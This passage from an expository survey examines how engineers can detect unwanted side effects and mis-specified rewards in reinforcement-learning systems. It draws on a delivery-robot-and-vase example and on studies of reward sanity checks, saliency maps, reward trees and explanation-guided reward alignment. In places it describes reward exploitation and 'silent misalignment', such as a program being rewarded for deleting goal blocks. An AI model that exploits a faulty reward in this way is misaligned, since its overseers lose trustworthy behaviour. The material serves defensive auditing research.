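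The noise floor helps prevent false alarms, but an average can hide a change in one place. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stored observations come from the junction. The delivery robot could break a vase there on every trip, yet its policy would appear 99 per cent unchanged if it acted as before in the other 990.

### Descriptions in words

The receptionist may prefer asking questions to watching clips or reading lists of disagreements. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a way for people to question a robot's controller, the program that chooses its actions. Programmers first attach everyday phrases to the robot's actions and to yes-or-no facts about its state, such as "carrying a parcel". The method then records which actions the robot takes in which states. People can ask when the robot does something, what it does under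 certain conditions, or why it didn't do something they expected.

To answer "When do you take the short corridor?", the method collects the states in which the robot does so and lists the facts that hold in each. It then merges descriptions that differ only in a fact that doesn't affect the choice. If the robot takes the corridor when it is at the junction with a parcel, whether the lights are on or off, the method leaves out the lights and answers "when I am at the junction and carrying a parcel". Before the furniture moved, the answer would have been that the robot never takes the corridor.

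These answers describe what the robot does and don't draw on the reward function. They can therefore reveal an effect that the reward function omits, but only if the programmers have included a phrase for it and somebody asks. For example, if the programmers had included the phrase "a vase is ahead", somebody could ask what the robot does in that situation and learn that it drives on. With an adaptive robot, the observations must also be recent. A month of records from before and after the furniture moved would mix two policies, and the answer would describe neither.

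A language model can write a general description of a program's behaviour without a question from the user. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converts 50 episodes into short captions of what the program observed and did, then prompts GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the patterns. It generates ten summaries and measures how close each is in meaning to the average of all ten. It keeps the fifth closest, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

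Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of six such programs between them, all in simple grid worlds, and wrote their own descriptions. The generated summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, and 82 per cent of the points in the summaries were correct, with partial matches counted as half in both figures. The model also made up some behaviour, such as one program frequently checking for walls in its path. None of the students who judged that statement agreed with it.

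A language model could help find side effects because it contains information about the world that the reward function leaves out. Given captions in which a vase is whole and then broken, its summary might well mention the breakage even if nobody had specified that vases matter. Admoni and colleagues didn't test this. Any such summary depends entirely on the captions, which in their experiments came from hand-written rules. If those rules don't mention vases, the summary can't either. A preference for summaries that aren't too specific could also make the summary omit a vase that breaks on one trip in fifty.

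### Measuring a behaviour over time

Once somebody suspects a particular behaviour, it is easier to track with a number than with a description. In the office, the obvious number is vases broken per delivery, which rises from 0 to 1 when the robot changes its route.

A behaviour measure of the kind Rachum and colleagues propose can't directly count vases broken per delivery, because it depends only on how likely the robot is to take each action. The nearest equivalent is $m(\pi)$, the probability that the robot turns into the short corridor at the junction. If every trip down the corridor breaks one vase, $m$ equals the number of vases broken per delivery. If only one trip in ten broke the vase, $m$ would still rise from 0 to 1, but breakages per delivery would rise only to 0.1. If the receptionist moved the vase to a shelf, $m$ would stay at 1 with no breakages, so an engineer would do well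 to record actual breakages too.

With this restriction, the measure needs no new trips or simulations. An engineer can store observations from the junction, feed them to each new version of the policy, and check the result before that version drives. The measure also plays no part in training, so a designer can chart fifty such measures without affecting what the robot learns, whereas adding a penalty for every imaginable kind of damage may distort it.

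#### Why this route and not the other?

Rachum and colleagues show how to turn two kinds of "why this and not that?" question into measures. One compares two actions given the same observation:

$$m(\pi) = \pi(\text{short} \mid o) - \pi(\text{long} \mid o)$$

For the delivery robot at the junction, this goes from −1 to +1. The other compares the probability of the same action under two different observations, such as with and without a person in the corridor. It wouldn't explain the change of route if the furniture can't be seen from the junction, since the robot's observation would be the same before and after. The relevant comparison here is between the old policy and the new one.

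#### Tracing the cause

The third step is to ask what made $m$ rise. Rachum and colleagues propose adapting a method that traces a policy's behaviour back to individual training records. A policy stored in a neural network depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. Differentiating $m$ shows how a small change in each of these numbers would strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Each training record $z_i$ also pushes the numbers in some direction, and the method compares the two:

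$$I_i = \bigl\langle \nabla_\theta\, m(\pi_\theta),\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, z_i) \bigr\rangle$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training objective. A positive score means that the record pushed the policy towards the behaviour.

A small version of the calculation is possible for the office. A robot that always takes the better route jumps from 0 to 1, which leaves nothing to differentiate, so let it choose the short route with a probability that rises smoothly with the Q-values:

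$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_{\text{short}} - Q_{\text{long}})}}$$

1. Before the furniture moves, the Q-values are 3 and 4, so $m$ = 0.27.
2. The derivative of $m$ with respect to $Q_{\text{long}}$ is $-m(1-m)$, or about −0.20. A fall in the long route's value therefore makes the short route more likely.
3. The first trip past the rearranged furniture returns 2 when the robot expected 4. If the robot corrects a quarter of the error, $Q_{\text{long}}$ drops by 0.5.
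4. The trip's score is −0.20 × −0.5, or about +0.10. The true increase in $m$ is 0.11.

The records with high scores would all be trips along the long route, and none would involve the vase. An engineer reading them would see that the trips had become two moves longer, and could conclude that the furniture was the cause and that the vase penalty had been only just large enough. A list of Q-values at the junction would show that the long route had become less attractive, but not when or why.

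The method scores only the latest round of training, so it would miss a record that mattered because it led the robot to collect different experience later. Rachum and colleagues outline two other adaptations. One calculates how much each feature the robot observes contributes to $m$, though an exact calculation gets slow beyond about 20 features. The other searches for the smallest change to a policy that would bring $m$ down to a chosen level. In the office, that would be a change at the junction only. All three are still proposals, so we don't yet know how well they would work on a real robot.

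#### Choosing the observations

Even a simple measure requires someone to choose the observations it covers. To measure collisions in their simulated motorway car, Rachum and colleagues picked six moments by hand. In each, one action (steering left, steering right or speeding up) led to a crash two time steps later. The measure is the average probability of that action across the six moments.

They acknowledge two problems. One car may pull out to overtake at 20 metres and another at 10, and a measure based on observations at 20 metres would give the second car a misleadingly low score. A policy may also behave nonsensically in situations it never visits. An adaptive robot makes both problems worse, because it can drift away from the situations the observations cover. If the new furniture makes the delivery robot approach the junction from the other side, the stored pictures no longer show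 anything it sees, so a value of 0 may offer little reassurance.

### A dashboard for software that learns online

Feit and colleagues developed XRL-DINE, a dashboard that combines several of these ideas and that engineers can use while a system is learning. They tested it on a simulated web application called SWIM, not on a robot. SWIM has to handle a changing number of visitors, and the learning program can add or remove servers or change how many visitors receive optional extras such as product recommendations. The program keeps separate Q-values for three parts of its reward: user satisfaction, revenue and running costs.

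The dashboard plots states, actions and rewards over time and adds three kinds of information:

- **Dominance.** A bar chart shows how much each part contributes to each possible action. In one version, the method subtracts each part's value for its worst action, so that only the differences remain.
- **Disagreement.** A coloured mark appears when one part alone would have led to a different action and strongly favours it. Feit and colleagues call this an "important interaction" and a later paper calls it an "uncertain action".
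- **Extremes.** Another mark appears when every possible next state is worth less, or more, to one part than the current state. This requires predicting the next states, so the method trains a separate network to do so from stored experience.

Thresholds control how many marks people see. Over 62,000 time steps, changing the threshold for disagreements could vary the number of steps marked from almost none to all of them.

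For the delivery robot with a vase penalty of 3, the relative dominance chart would contain these numbers:

| Part | Short route, before | Long route, before | Short route, after | Long route, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Vase | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **3** |

Before the furniture moves, the robot takes the long route, although the movement part scores the short one higher. Afterwards the robot takes the short route, although the vase part scores the long one higher. With a low enough threshold, the mark at the junction would change colour on the day the robot changed its route. The dashboard's text version would show that the long route is better for the vase but that saving moves currently matters more.

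The plotted rewards could even give a warning beforehand. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) interprets a sudden fall in one part's reward as a sign that the surroundings have changed and the program hasn't yet learned enough about the change. In the office, the movement reward would fall from −6 to −8 per trip while the robot was still taking the long route. An engineer who noticed this could raise the vase penalty in time.

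If the reward function had no part for the vase, no part would count against the short route before or after, and the junction would not be marked.

Metzger and colleagues' example shows how much detail the dashboard can give about effects the reward function does count. As the number of requests rose, the program stopped offering extras and cut the servers from ten to eight, which reduced revenue. The revenue part of the reward function would have led it to add servers for almost the whole period. At one step, user satisfaction contributed most to the decision to change nothing, but the program wouldn't have made that decision without the small contribution from running costs. An engineer who thought the program was losing too much revenue would know which weights to reconsider.

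#### The user study

Metzger and colleagues asked software engineers to use the dashboard in an online questionnaire, and 54 people completed it. Most were students or researchers, and only 11 per cent worked in industry. They saw 21 time steps from the web application, but not the reward function, and answered eight single-choice questions about why the system was in a certain state, why the program had made a decision and which goal it was pursuing.

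| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, all 54 participants | 76% |
| Correct answers, the 22 who had passed every check on the instructions | 82% |
| Correct answers expected from guessing | 21% |
| Average time per question | 1 min 17 s |
| Participants with all eight answers correct | 33% |
| Positive ratings for usefulness | 64% |
| Positive ratings for ease of use | 53% |

People could read the dashboard, and most did so quickly. But two of the questions about why the program chose one action over another, the kind an engineer would ask about the vase, were among the hardest, with 61 and 63 per cent correct.

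The study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argue that one would have been unfair, since people without the dashboard would have had no realistic chance of understanding the program's decisions. That may be true of people with no information at all, but the dashboard also contains ordinary charts of states, actions and rewards. A group with only those charts would have shown how much the explanations added, and Metzger and colleagues suggest comparing different parts of the dashboard in future work. None of the eight questions asked participants to find a mistake in the reward function, so the study measures how well they understood the program's priorities but doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

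## Reading the trade-offs in the reward function itself

An engineer can also look for faults in the reward function directly. If the delivery robot loses 1 point for each move and 3 points for a broken vase, one vase counts for as much as three moves. This ratio is the same in any building and with any arrangement of furniture, and the engineer can work it out before the robot makes a trip.

### Why inspect the reward function separately

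A goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but knows that they will arrive at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect the behaviour of learning programs to grow more complex much faster than human goals as the programs become more capable. Inspecting the reward function also helps to locate a fault, because a trained robot's misbehaviour alone often doesn't show whether the reward function was wrong or the robot learned it badly.

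A policy is also specific to one robot in one environment. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, point out that a reward function can help people understand how a robot with a different body, or in a different environment, would act. For the same reason, an adaptive robot's reward function is a more stable thing to inspect than its policy, which may change over time.

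How to inspect a reward function depends on where it came from. An engineer can read every term of a hand-written one, and the difficulty is working out what the terms imply together. A learned reward function is usually a neural network that engineers have trained on demonstrations or on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In the second case, they typically assume that the probability of a person choosing behaviour $B$ over behaviour $A$ is

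$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,G(A) - G(B)}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward that the network gives to a behaviour. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. No line in the result states the price of a vase, so an engineer first has to find out what the output depends on.

### Two checks for hand-written rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail, largely by writing to the authors, because only one had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip. They propose eight sanity checks, two of which test trade-offs directly.

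The simpler check compares how people and the reward function rank the same trips. The engineer picks two trips, one of which people would clearly prefer, and calculates the return of each. If the worse trip doesn't have the lower return, the reward function is flawed. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

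One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for moving fully into the other lane. For a journey of 1 km at 60 km/h, the returns are

- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501
- parked: 0
- safe arrival: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

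The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. An engineer who only checked that the reward function had a collision term would have found nothing wrong.

The other check finds an indifference point. It needs three outcomes: a safe choice, a gamble that succeeds and a gamble that fails. The engineer then solves for the probability of success $p$ at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe choice:

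$$G(\text{safe}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{failure})$$

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes gets past the vase without touching it. The long route is safe and returns 4. With a vase penalty of 3, the short route returns 6 if the vase survives and 3 if it breaks. If p is the vase's chance of surviving, the two routes have equal expected returns when 4 = 6p + 3(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. The robot will therefore take the short route whenever that chance is above one in three. The receptionist may not know whether 3 is the right penalty, but can probably say whether saving two moves is worth a two-in-three risk to the vase.

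Knox and colleagues applied this check to the two driving rewards that had passed the first one. In the first, a car has to cross a junction on a path of about 20 metres. A crash returns −10.1, waiting until time runs out returns −1, and a successful crossing returns 0.8:

$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = 0.83$$

That is about five successful crossings for every crash, or one collision per 0.11 km. Under the other reward function, driving and staying parked have equal expected return at one collision per 1.02 km. (The return printed for a crash in that calculation, −515.71, omits a term for speed. The 1.02 km follows from the correct value, about −2,342.) Even under this stricter function, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. None of the nine functions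 required safer driving than that teenager's.

These figures depend on many assumptions about speeds and path lengths, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap. One of the seven functions that failed the first check was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A high collision penalty may teach a car to stand still, as happened with MacGlashan and colleagues' two-legged walker, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually, which worked for the walker. The low penalty is then used only temporarily during training, and the final reward function contains the trade-off that people want.

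### Where the numbers come from

A penalty of 3 makes the robot treat a vase as worth three moves, but it is weak evidence that any person values the vase that way. Knox and colleagues asked how the rewards in eight driving papers were designed. In all eight cases, the designers said they had used trial and error, adjusting the function until the car learned to drive acceptably. Weights chosen this way partly reflect what helped a particular learning algorithm in a particular amount of training time.

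At least 13 of the 19 reward functions also contained shaping rewards, like those in Lunar Lander. One of them penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Unless designers separate shaping rewards from the goals, a reader can't be sure which terms describe something people want for its own sake. The designers had not explicitly separated them in any of the eight shaped functions that Knox and colleagues studied closely.

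Even a reward term for a real goal can have odd implications. Suppose a car's reward is the share of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway then averages 0.5 per trip, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

They suggest expressing everything in money, which would at least give all the terms the same unit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. In the office, one could divide the price of a new vase by the cost of a move. But the vase was a gift, and it may be worth far more to the receptionist than its shop price.

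Comparing trips can also expose an omitted effect. Under the delivery robot's original reward function, a trip down the short corridor has a return of 6 whether or not the robot breaks the vase. People would prefer the trip that leaves the vase whole, so the equal returns reveal the omission. This works even if the robot's state doesn't represent the vase, because the engineer can describe the two trips in ordinary words and add up the rewards. But somebody has to think of comparing them, and a checklist may help. Knox and colleagues offer one for cars that includes wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and residents.

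### What a learned reward function depends on

The same checks work on a learned reward function, since anyone can feed it two trips and compare the totals, but they don't show which parts of the input produced those totals. Michaud and colleagues tried to find out by training neural networks to imitate known reward functions, so that they could compare each network with the original.

They began with saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that shows how strongly the output depends on each part of an image. One way to make such a map is to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the reward. Another is to blur one region at a time. They then tested their guesses with counterfactual inputs, images altered by hand.

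In one experiment, a program moved around a small grid and earned 1 for covering a goal block. The true reward function finds the goal in the image from before the move and checks whether the program covers it in the image from after the move. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it gave 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. The altered images supported this:

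- With the goal removed altogether, the network gave almost 1 instead of 0.
- With two goals, one of which the program had just reached, it gave almost 0 instead of 1.
- With many goals, it gave a large negative number.

The network's output closely matched the true reward on ordinary images, so testing it on more of them would not have revealed a problem. But if the grid had contained an object that deleted goal blocks, a program trained on this network's output would have been rewarded for using that object.

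Another network had learned the rewards in Seaquest, an arcade game in which the displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward. Its saliency map was brightest over the score display. In Breakout, where the display changes one step after the reward, the network depended mainly on the position of the ball.

In the office, an engineer could give a learned reward function two pictures of the corridor, one with the vase whole and one with it broken. If both received the same reward, the engineer would know that the function ignores the damage. A saliency map doesn't require anyone to think of the vase beforehand, but it would show the omission only as a blank patch, like those for the carpet and the ceiling.

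Saliency maps also give false alarms. When Michaud and colleagues put two goals in the grid, the first network's output was badly wrong, yet programs trained on it performed almost as well as programs trained on the true reward. Removing the score from Seaquest made the other network's output much noisier, but a program trained on that output still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect on the best policy, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely. A saliency map can't distinguish changes in output that affect the best policy from changes that don't. Michaud and colleagues also warn that the techniques can give a false sense of security, because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to find them.

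### Pairs of behaviours with their rewards

Altering images by hand is slow and may produce situations that could never occur. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, generates comparisons automatically. Each explanation shows two short stretches of behaviour that begin in the same state, with the average reward for each. For example, a car might receive 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving.

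They score each pair on six criteria, scale the scores to between 0 and 1, and take their weighted sum. The table gives the most informative of the 30 sets of weights they tried.

| Criterion | What it favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Two behaviours that are otherwise similar | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short behaviours | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | 0.58 |
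| State importance | Starting points where the policy strongly favours some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | Alternatives with a high reward, which a trained program might plausibly choose | 0.30 |

The best of their algorithms adapts a search method from game-playing programs:

1. It takes each state in a recorded trip as a possible starting point.
2. From there, it builds an alternative one action at a time. Before choosing each action, it tries out random continuations and scores the resulting pairs.
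3. It adds the action with the best scores. One of the options is to stop.
4. It cuts the recorded trip to the same length as the alternative, and finally keeps the best pair from all the starting points.

A faster algorithm departs from the recorded trip for three actions and then follows the trained policy. A third, for comparison, acts at random.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network that stood in for a human reader. The reward function came from 1,000 demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where a player rescues seven people and fights the fire. The network received 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the time spent using an item, and learned to predict the rewards. The researchers measured how well its predictions correlated with the real rewards for new pairs. It did best with pairs from the search algorithm, significantly worse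 with pairs from the faster algorithm, and much worse with random pairs. The search took about 15 seconds per pair and the faster algorithm about 5.

The best correlations were no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for only about a third of the variation in reward. The study also used only one learned reward function and no human readers. People may well need shorter and simpler comparisons than a neural network does.

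The emphasis on validity is a drawback for finding side effects. The original function would give the same reward to two trips that differ only in whether the vase breaks, so the pair would score zero on validity, the most heavily weighted criterion. A search for pairs that look different to people but earn the same reward would work better.

Comparing short stretches can also mislead. Suppose the recorded trip is the long route, the alternative is the short one, and the vase penalty is 3. The method would cut both to four moves. By then the short route has earned 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, or 0.75 per move, while the long one has earned −4, or −1 per move. A reader would conclude that the reward function favours breaking the vase, although the complete long route returns 4 and the short one returns 3.

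### Reward functions in a readable form

Designers can avoid some of this investigation by learning a reward function in a form that people can read. One such form is a reward tree, a branching series of tests on the state, such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50. Each path through the tree ends in a reward.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared such trees with neural networks on three simulated tasks in which one aircraft manoeuvres relative to another. A computer used the true reward function to supply 1,000 comparisons between pairs of flights. The table shows how much performance the aircraft lost by using a learned reward function. A score of 0 means the aircraft flew as well as it did with the true one, and 1 means it did no better than acting at random.

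| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees did slightly worse each time, but they had only about 20 end points, few enough for a person to read through. The best tree for the chase had correctly learned a steep penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. It hadn't learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, since the lowest distance the tree tested for was 43.3.

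Bewley and colleagues could also trace the altitude penalty to 30 moments in four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that went too low and one that visited the neighbouring branch instead, the computer had chosen the second. With a tree for the delivery robot, an engineer could likewise find out whose judgements had determined the weight given to the vase.

Kalra and Brown found an omitted effect by reading a reward function in the form of a tree. Their program had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. They learned the reward function from comparisons between random attempts, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The tree rewarded a nearly upright pole but had no clear test for the cart's position, although the position was one of its two inputs.

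A program trained on this tree scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, the score fell to about 8, compared with 172 for a program trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same comparisons had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could see it only by training and testing a program. They use the term silent misalignment for cases like this, where good performance hides a faulty reward function. Something similar could happen in the office if people compared trips only while a locked door kept the robot away from the vase.

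Reading the tree was enough here because it had only two inputs and three tests. On images of handwritten digits, a deeper tree performed almost as well as a neural network, but Kalra and Brown found the tree hard to interpret. The trees did clearly worse on two Atari games. By a measure that ignores the best and worst runs, the best tree scored 29 on Breakout and 95 on Beam Rider, while the neural network scored 49 and 255.

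Those best scores also came from blending the rewards at all of a tree's end points, so a reward can't be traced to one path. Using a single path is easier to interpret but gives the program less guidance while it learns. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) argues that each test in the tree should use only one feature, because tests that combine many features are far harder to read.

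### What people understand

A readable reward function can still be too much to take in. Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of presenting one in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). The more features the function had, the harder people had to work and the less they understood. Giving people the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information increased their workload. Grouping related features under broader headings was the next best approach. In complex settings it also reduced the workload, and people rated it more favourably.

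Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, form such groups automatically by maximising

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the full set of features, $Y$ is the reward and $Z$ is the group that a reader sees. The first term measures how much the groups reveal about the reward, and the second measures how much detail they retain. A larger $\beta$ gives fewer, broader groups. In experiments on moving through a grid and collecting coloured samples, more detailed explanations were associated with a higher workload, and explanations that predicted the reward less accurately were associated with a poorer understanding of what the features were worth.

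Grouping by reward is risky when the aim is to find side effects. If the reward function ignores the vase, nothing in the reward distinguishes a broken vase from a whole one, or from any other detail that doesn't affect the reward, so the omission would be hidden in a general group with zero reward. A mis-weighted effect could also be hidden if its group included damage with a similar penalty that everyone agreed was fair. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the full list, despite the extra work.

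Knowing the weights is also different from knowing what a robot will do. Sanneman's *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) analysed several measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches the robot's, and found two separate components, one concerning the features and their weights and the other the behaviour that follows from them. In the experiments on automatic grouping, less accurate explanations were associated with worse predictions of behaviour in the grid but not in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to display. Someone could know that the reward function subtracts 1 for a move and 3 for a vase, and still not foresee what the delivery robot will do after someone rearranges the furniture.

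### Why a readable reward function can still surprise

The main objection to this approach is that a reward function has no effects by itself, because what a robot does also depends on its surroundings and on how it learns. The delivery robot changed its route when the furniture moved, although its reward function stayed the same. Kalra and Brown's cart stayed on its track until somebody changed the starting position. Knox and colleagues add that designers who tune a reward function by trial and error may train the final robot for longer than the test versions, with unknown effects.

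Reward functions that look different can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose the designers give every position in the office a score, $\Phi$, and add $\Phi(s_{\text{next}}) - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, to guide the robot towards the front desk. The additions along any route sum to the score of the desk minus the score of the junction. If this difference is 6, the returns of 3 and 4 become 9 and 10, and the robot still takes the long route. Someone reading the rewards move by move might think the robot now gains from moving about.

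This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from individual rewards, but a much weaker one to comparing complete trips, because the additions and any change of scale cancel out in those comparisons. The exchange rate of three moves per vase also still applies if the furniture changes, whereas a description of the robot's current route would not.

The exchange rate doesn't show how often the robot will face the choice, or whether the robot has learned well enough to choose correctly. An engineer needs a floor plan to find where avoiding a vase takes more than three extra moves, and trial runs to check what the robot has learned to do there.

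## Asking a person to approve or correct the explanation

An engineer with a floor plan can find where the delivery robot will break the vase, but may not know what the vase is worth. The receptionist knows its worth, but is unlikely to write a reward function or read one term by term. Some researchers have therefore tried asking people like the receptionist simpler questions, such as whether an explanation of the reward looks right, and changing the reward function based on the answers.

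### Several reward functions that fit the same trips

A reward function that a robot learns from people's judgements can be wrong in ways that those judgements don't reveal. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, illustrate this with a self-driving car. In the recorded trips, every dog that crosses the road is with a pedestrian, and the driver always stops. Four reward functions fit these recordings equally well, but they disagree about situations that the recordings leave out:

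| The reward function favours stopping for | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stop | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stop | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians or dogs | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| All objects | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

People want the car to learn the third, but it might learn any of them. More recordings won't help if dogs still never appear alone, and people don't want to drive at stray dogs to collect the missing examples. In Mahmud and colleagues' tests with up to 2,048 recorded trips, reward functions that used a simple weighted sum stopped improving after 128 trips, and those that used neural networks stopped improving after 1,024.

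Their method, REVEALE, asks the car to explain its reward in a situation that does occur in the recordings. The explanation consists of the reward and a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024), in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, give example scores for a car that has learned the second function and meets a pedestrian with dogs:

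- pedestrian: 0.25
- dogs: 0.15
- pedestrian and dogs together: 0.5
- object: 0.1

The low score for dogs suggests that the car might not stop for a lone dog. A tester can see this without having thought of that case before, as long as they know that dogs matter in their own right.

Something similar could happen in the office if the vase always stood on a strip of carpet. People who ranked the robot's trips would put those that broke the vase last, but all of those trips would also have crossed the carpet. The robot might learn a penalty of 3 for crossing the carpet and none for breaking the vase. It would spare the vase until somebody moved it onto the tiles. An explanation of the reward for a bad trip would then include the lines

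- on carpet: −3
- vase broken: 0

and the receptionist could object at once. Reward decomposition wouldn't produce the second line. But feature attribution lists the features of the robot's state, not the terms of the reward function, so an omitted effect gets a line of its own, with a zero next to it.

### From a rejected explanation to a new reward function

REVEALE works in a loop, which Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *REVEALE*, first described in a workshop paper:

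1. The robot starts from pairs of trips that people have ranked. It works out how probable each candidate reward function is and picks the most probable.
2. For each test state, it shows a person the reward and the feature attribution.
3. If the person approves, the robot records the explanation as correct. If not, it draws another candidate and shows that one's explanation too, and the person picks whichever is closer to the right reasoning. A person who knows the correct scores can simply supply them.
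4. The robot discards every candidate that conflicts with the answers and picks the most probable of the rest. The loop ends when an explanation passes every test.

In symbols, the probability of a reward function $R$ is

$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\,P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

where $D$ is the set of rankings and $C$ the set of answers about explanations. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $P(C \mid R)$ is zero for any function that conflicts with even one answer, and the same positive constant for all others.

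A tester's answer about an explanation can narrow down the possible reward weights when the recordings can't. Suppose the car's reward depends on two non-negative weights that add up to 1, one for pedestrians and one for dogs. Since pedestrians and dogs always appear together in the recordings, every such pair of weights fits them. The car explains a candidate with weights of 0.9 for pedestrians and 0.1 for dogs, and the tester rejects it. It then explains one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the tester says that this is closer. Only candidates whose weights are nearer to the second pair than to the first remain. The halfway point is a dog weight of 0.3, so the answer rules out the 30 per cent of candidates with a lower dog weight.

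Mahmud and colleagues proved that, for weighted sums, each comparison of two random explanations removes half the remaining candidates on average, so seven comparisons would remove 99 per cent. They warn that real explanations may not be random in the way the proof requires. In their experiments, reaching the best accuracy took 64 comparisons with weighted sums and 256 with neural networks.

### Results on five tasks

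Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five small simulated tasks, each with a trap in the training data. They compared three ways of scoring features. The gradient measures how much the reward changes when each feature changes very slightly. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the rewards of many similar states. The saliency map is the gradient without its plus or minus sign. The table gives the average reward in new surroundings when the feedback consisted of comparisons between explanations.

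| Task and trap | No explanations | Gradient | LIME | Saliency map | True reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water, which was always in the same place | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for dogs, which were always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava, which never appeared | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose safe roads, when roads with good phone reception also had more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
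| Collect coins and avoid enemies, which always had fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradient explanations brought the car close to the best possible result on four tasks and helped on the fifth. The lava result is especially relevant to omitted effects because none of the training trips included lava. The state had an entry for lava, so the robot's explanation included a score for it, and feedback on that score was enough to teach the robot to avoid lava.

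On the dog task, the saliency map did much worse than no explanation. The map omits the sign of each score, so a high score for dogs fits both a car that avoids them and a car that gains from driving on. The tester's feedback marked dogs as important, and the car sometimes inferred the wrong thing from it. The earlier workshop paper has a milder failure of this sort, in which LIME with comparisons scored 32.0 on the coin task, slightly below the 33.3 that the robot reached with no explanations.

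These results strongly support the mathematics, but they are not yet evidence about human testers, because Mahmud and colleagues assumed that all the feedback was correct and report no study with people. Comparing 256 pairs of score lists would also be a lot of work for a receptionist.

### Features that a teacher neglected

REVEALE depends on a person noticing a wrong score. A robot can also look for features that its teachers may have neglected, and ask about them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think of it.

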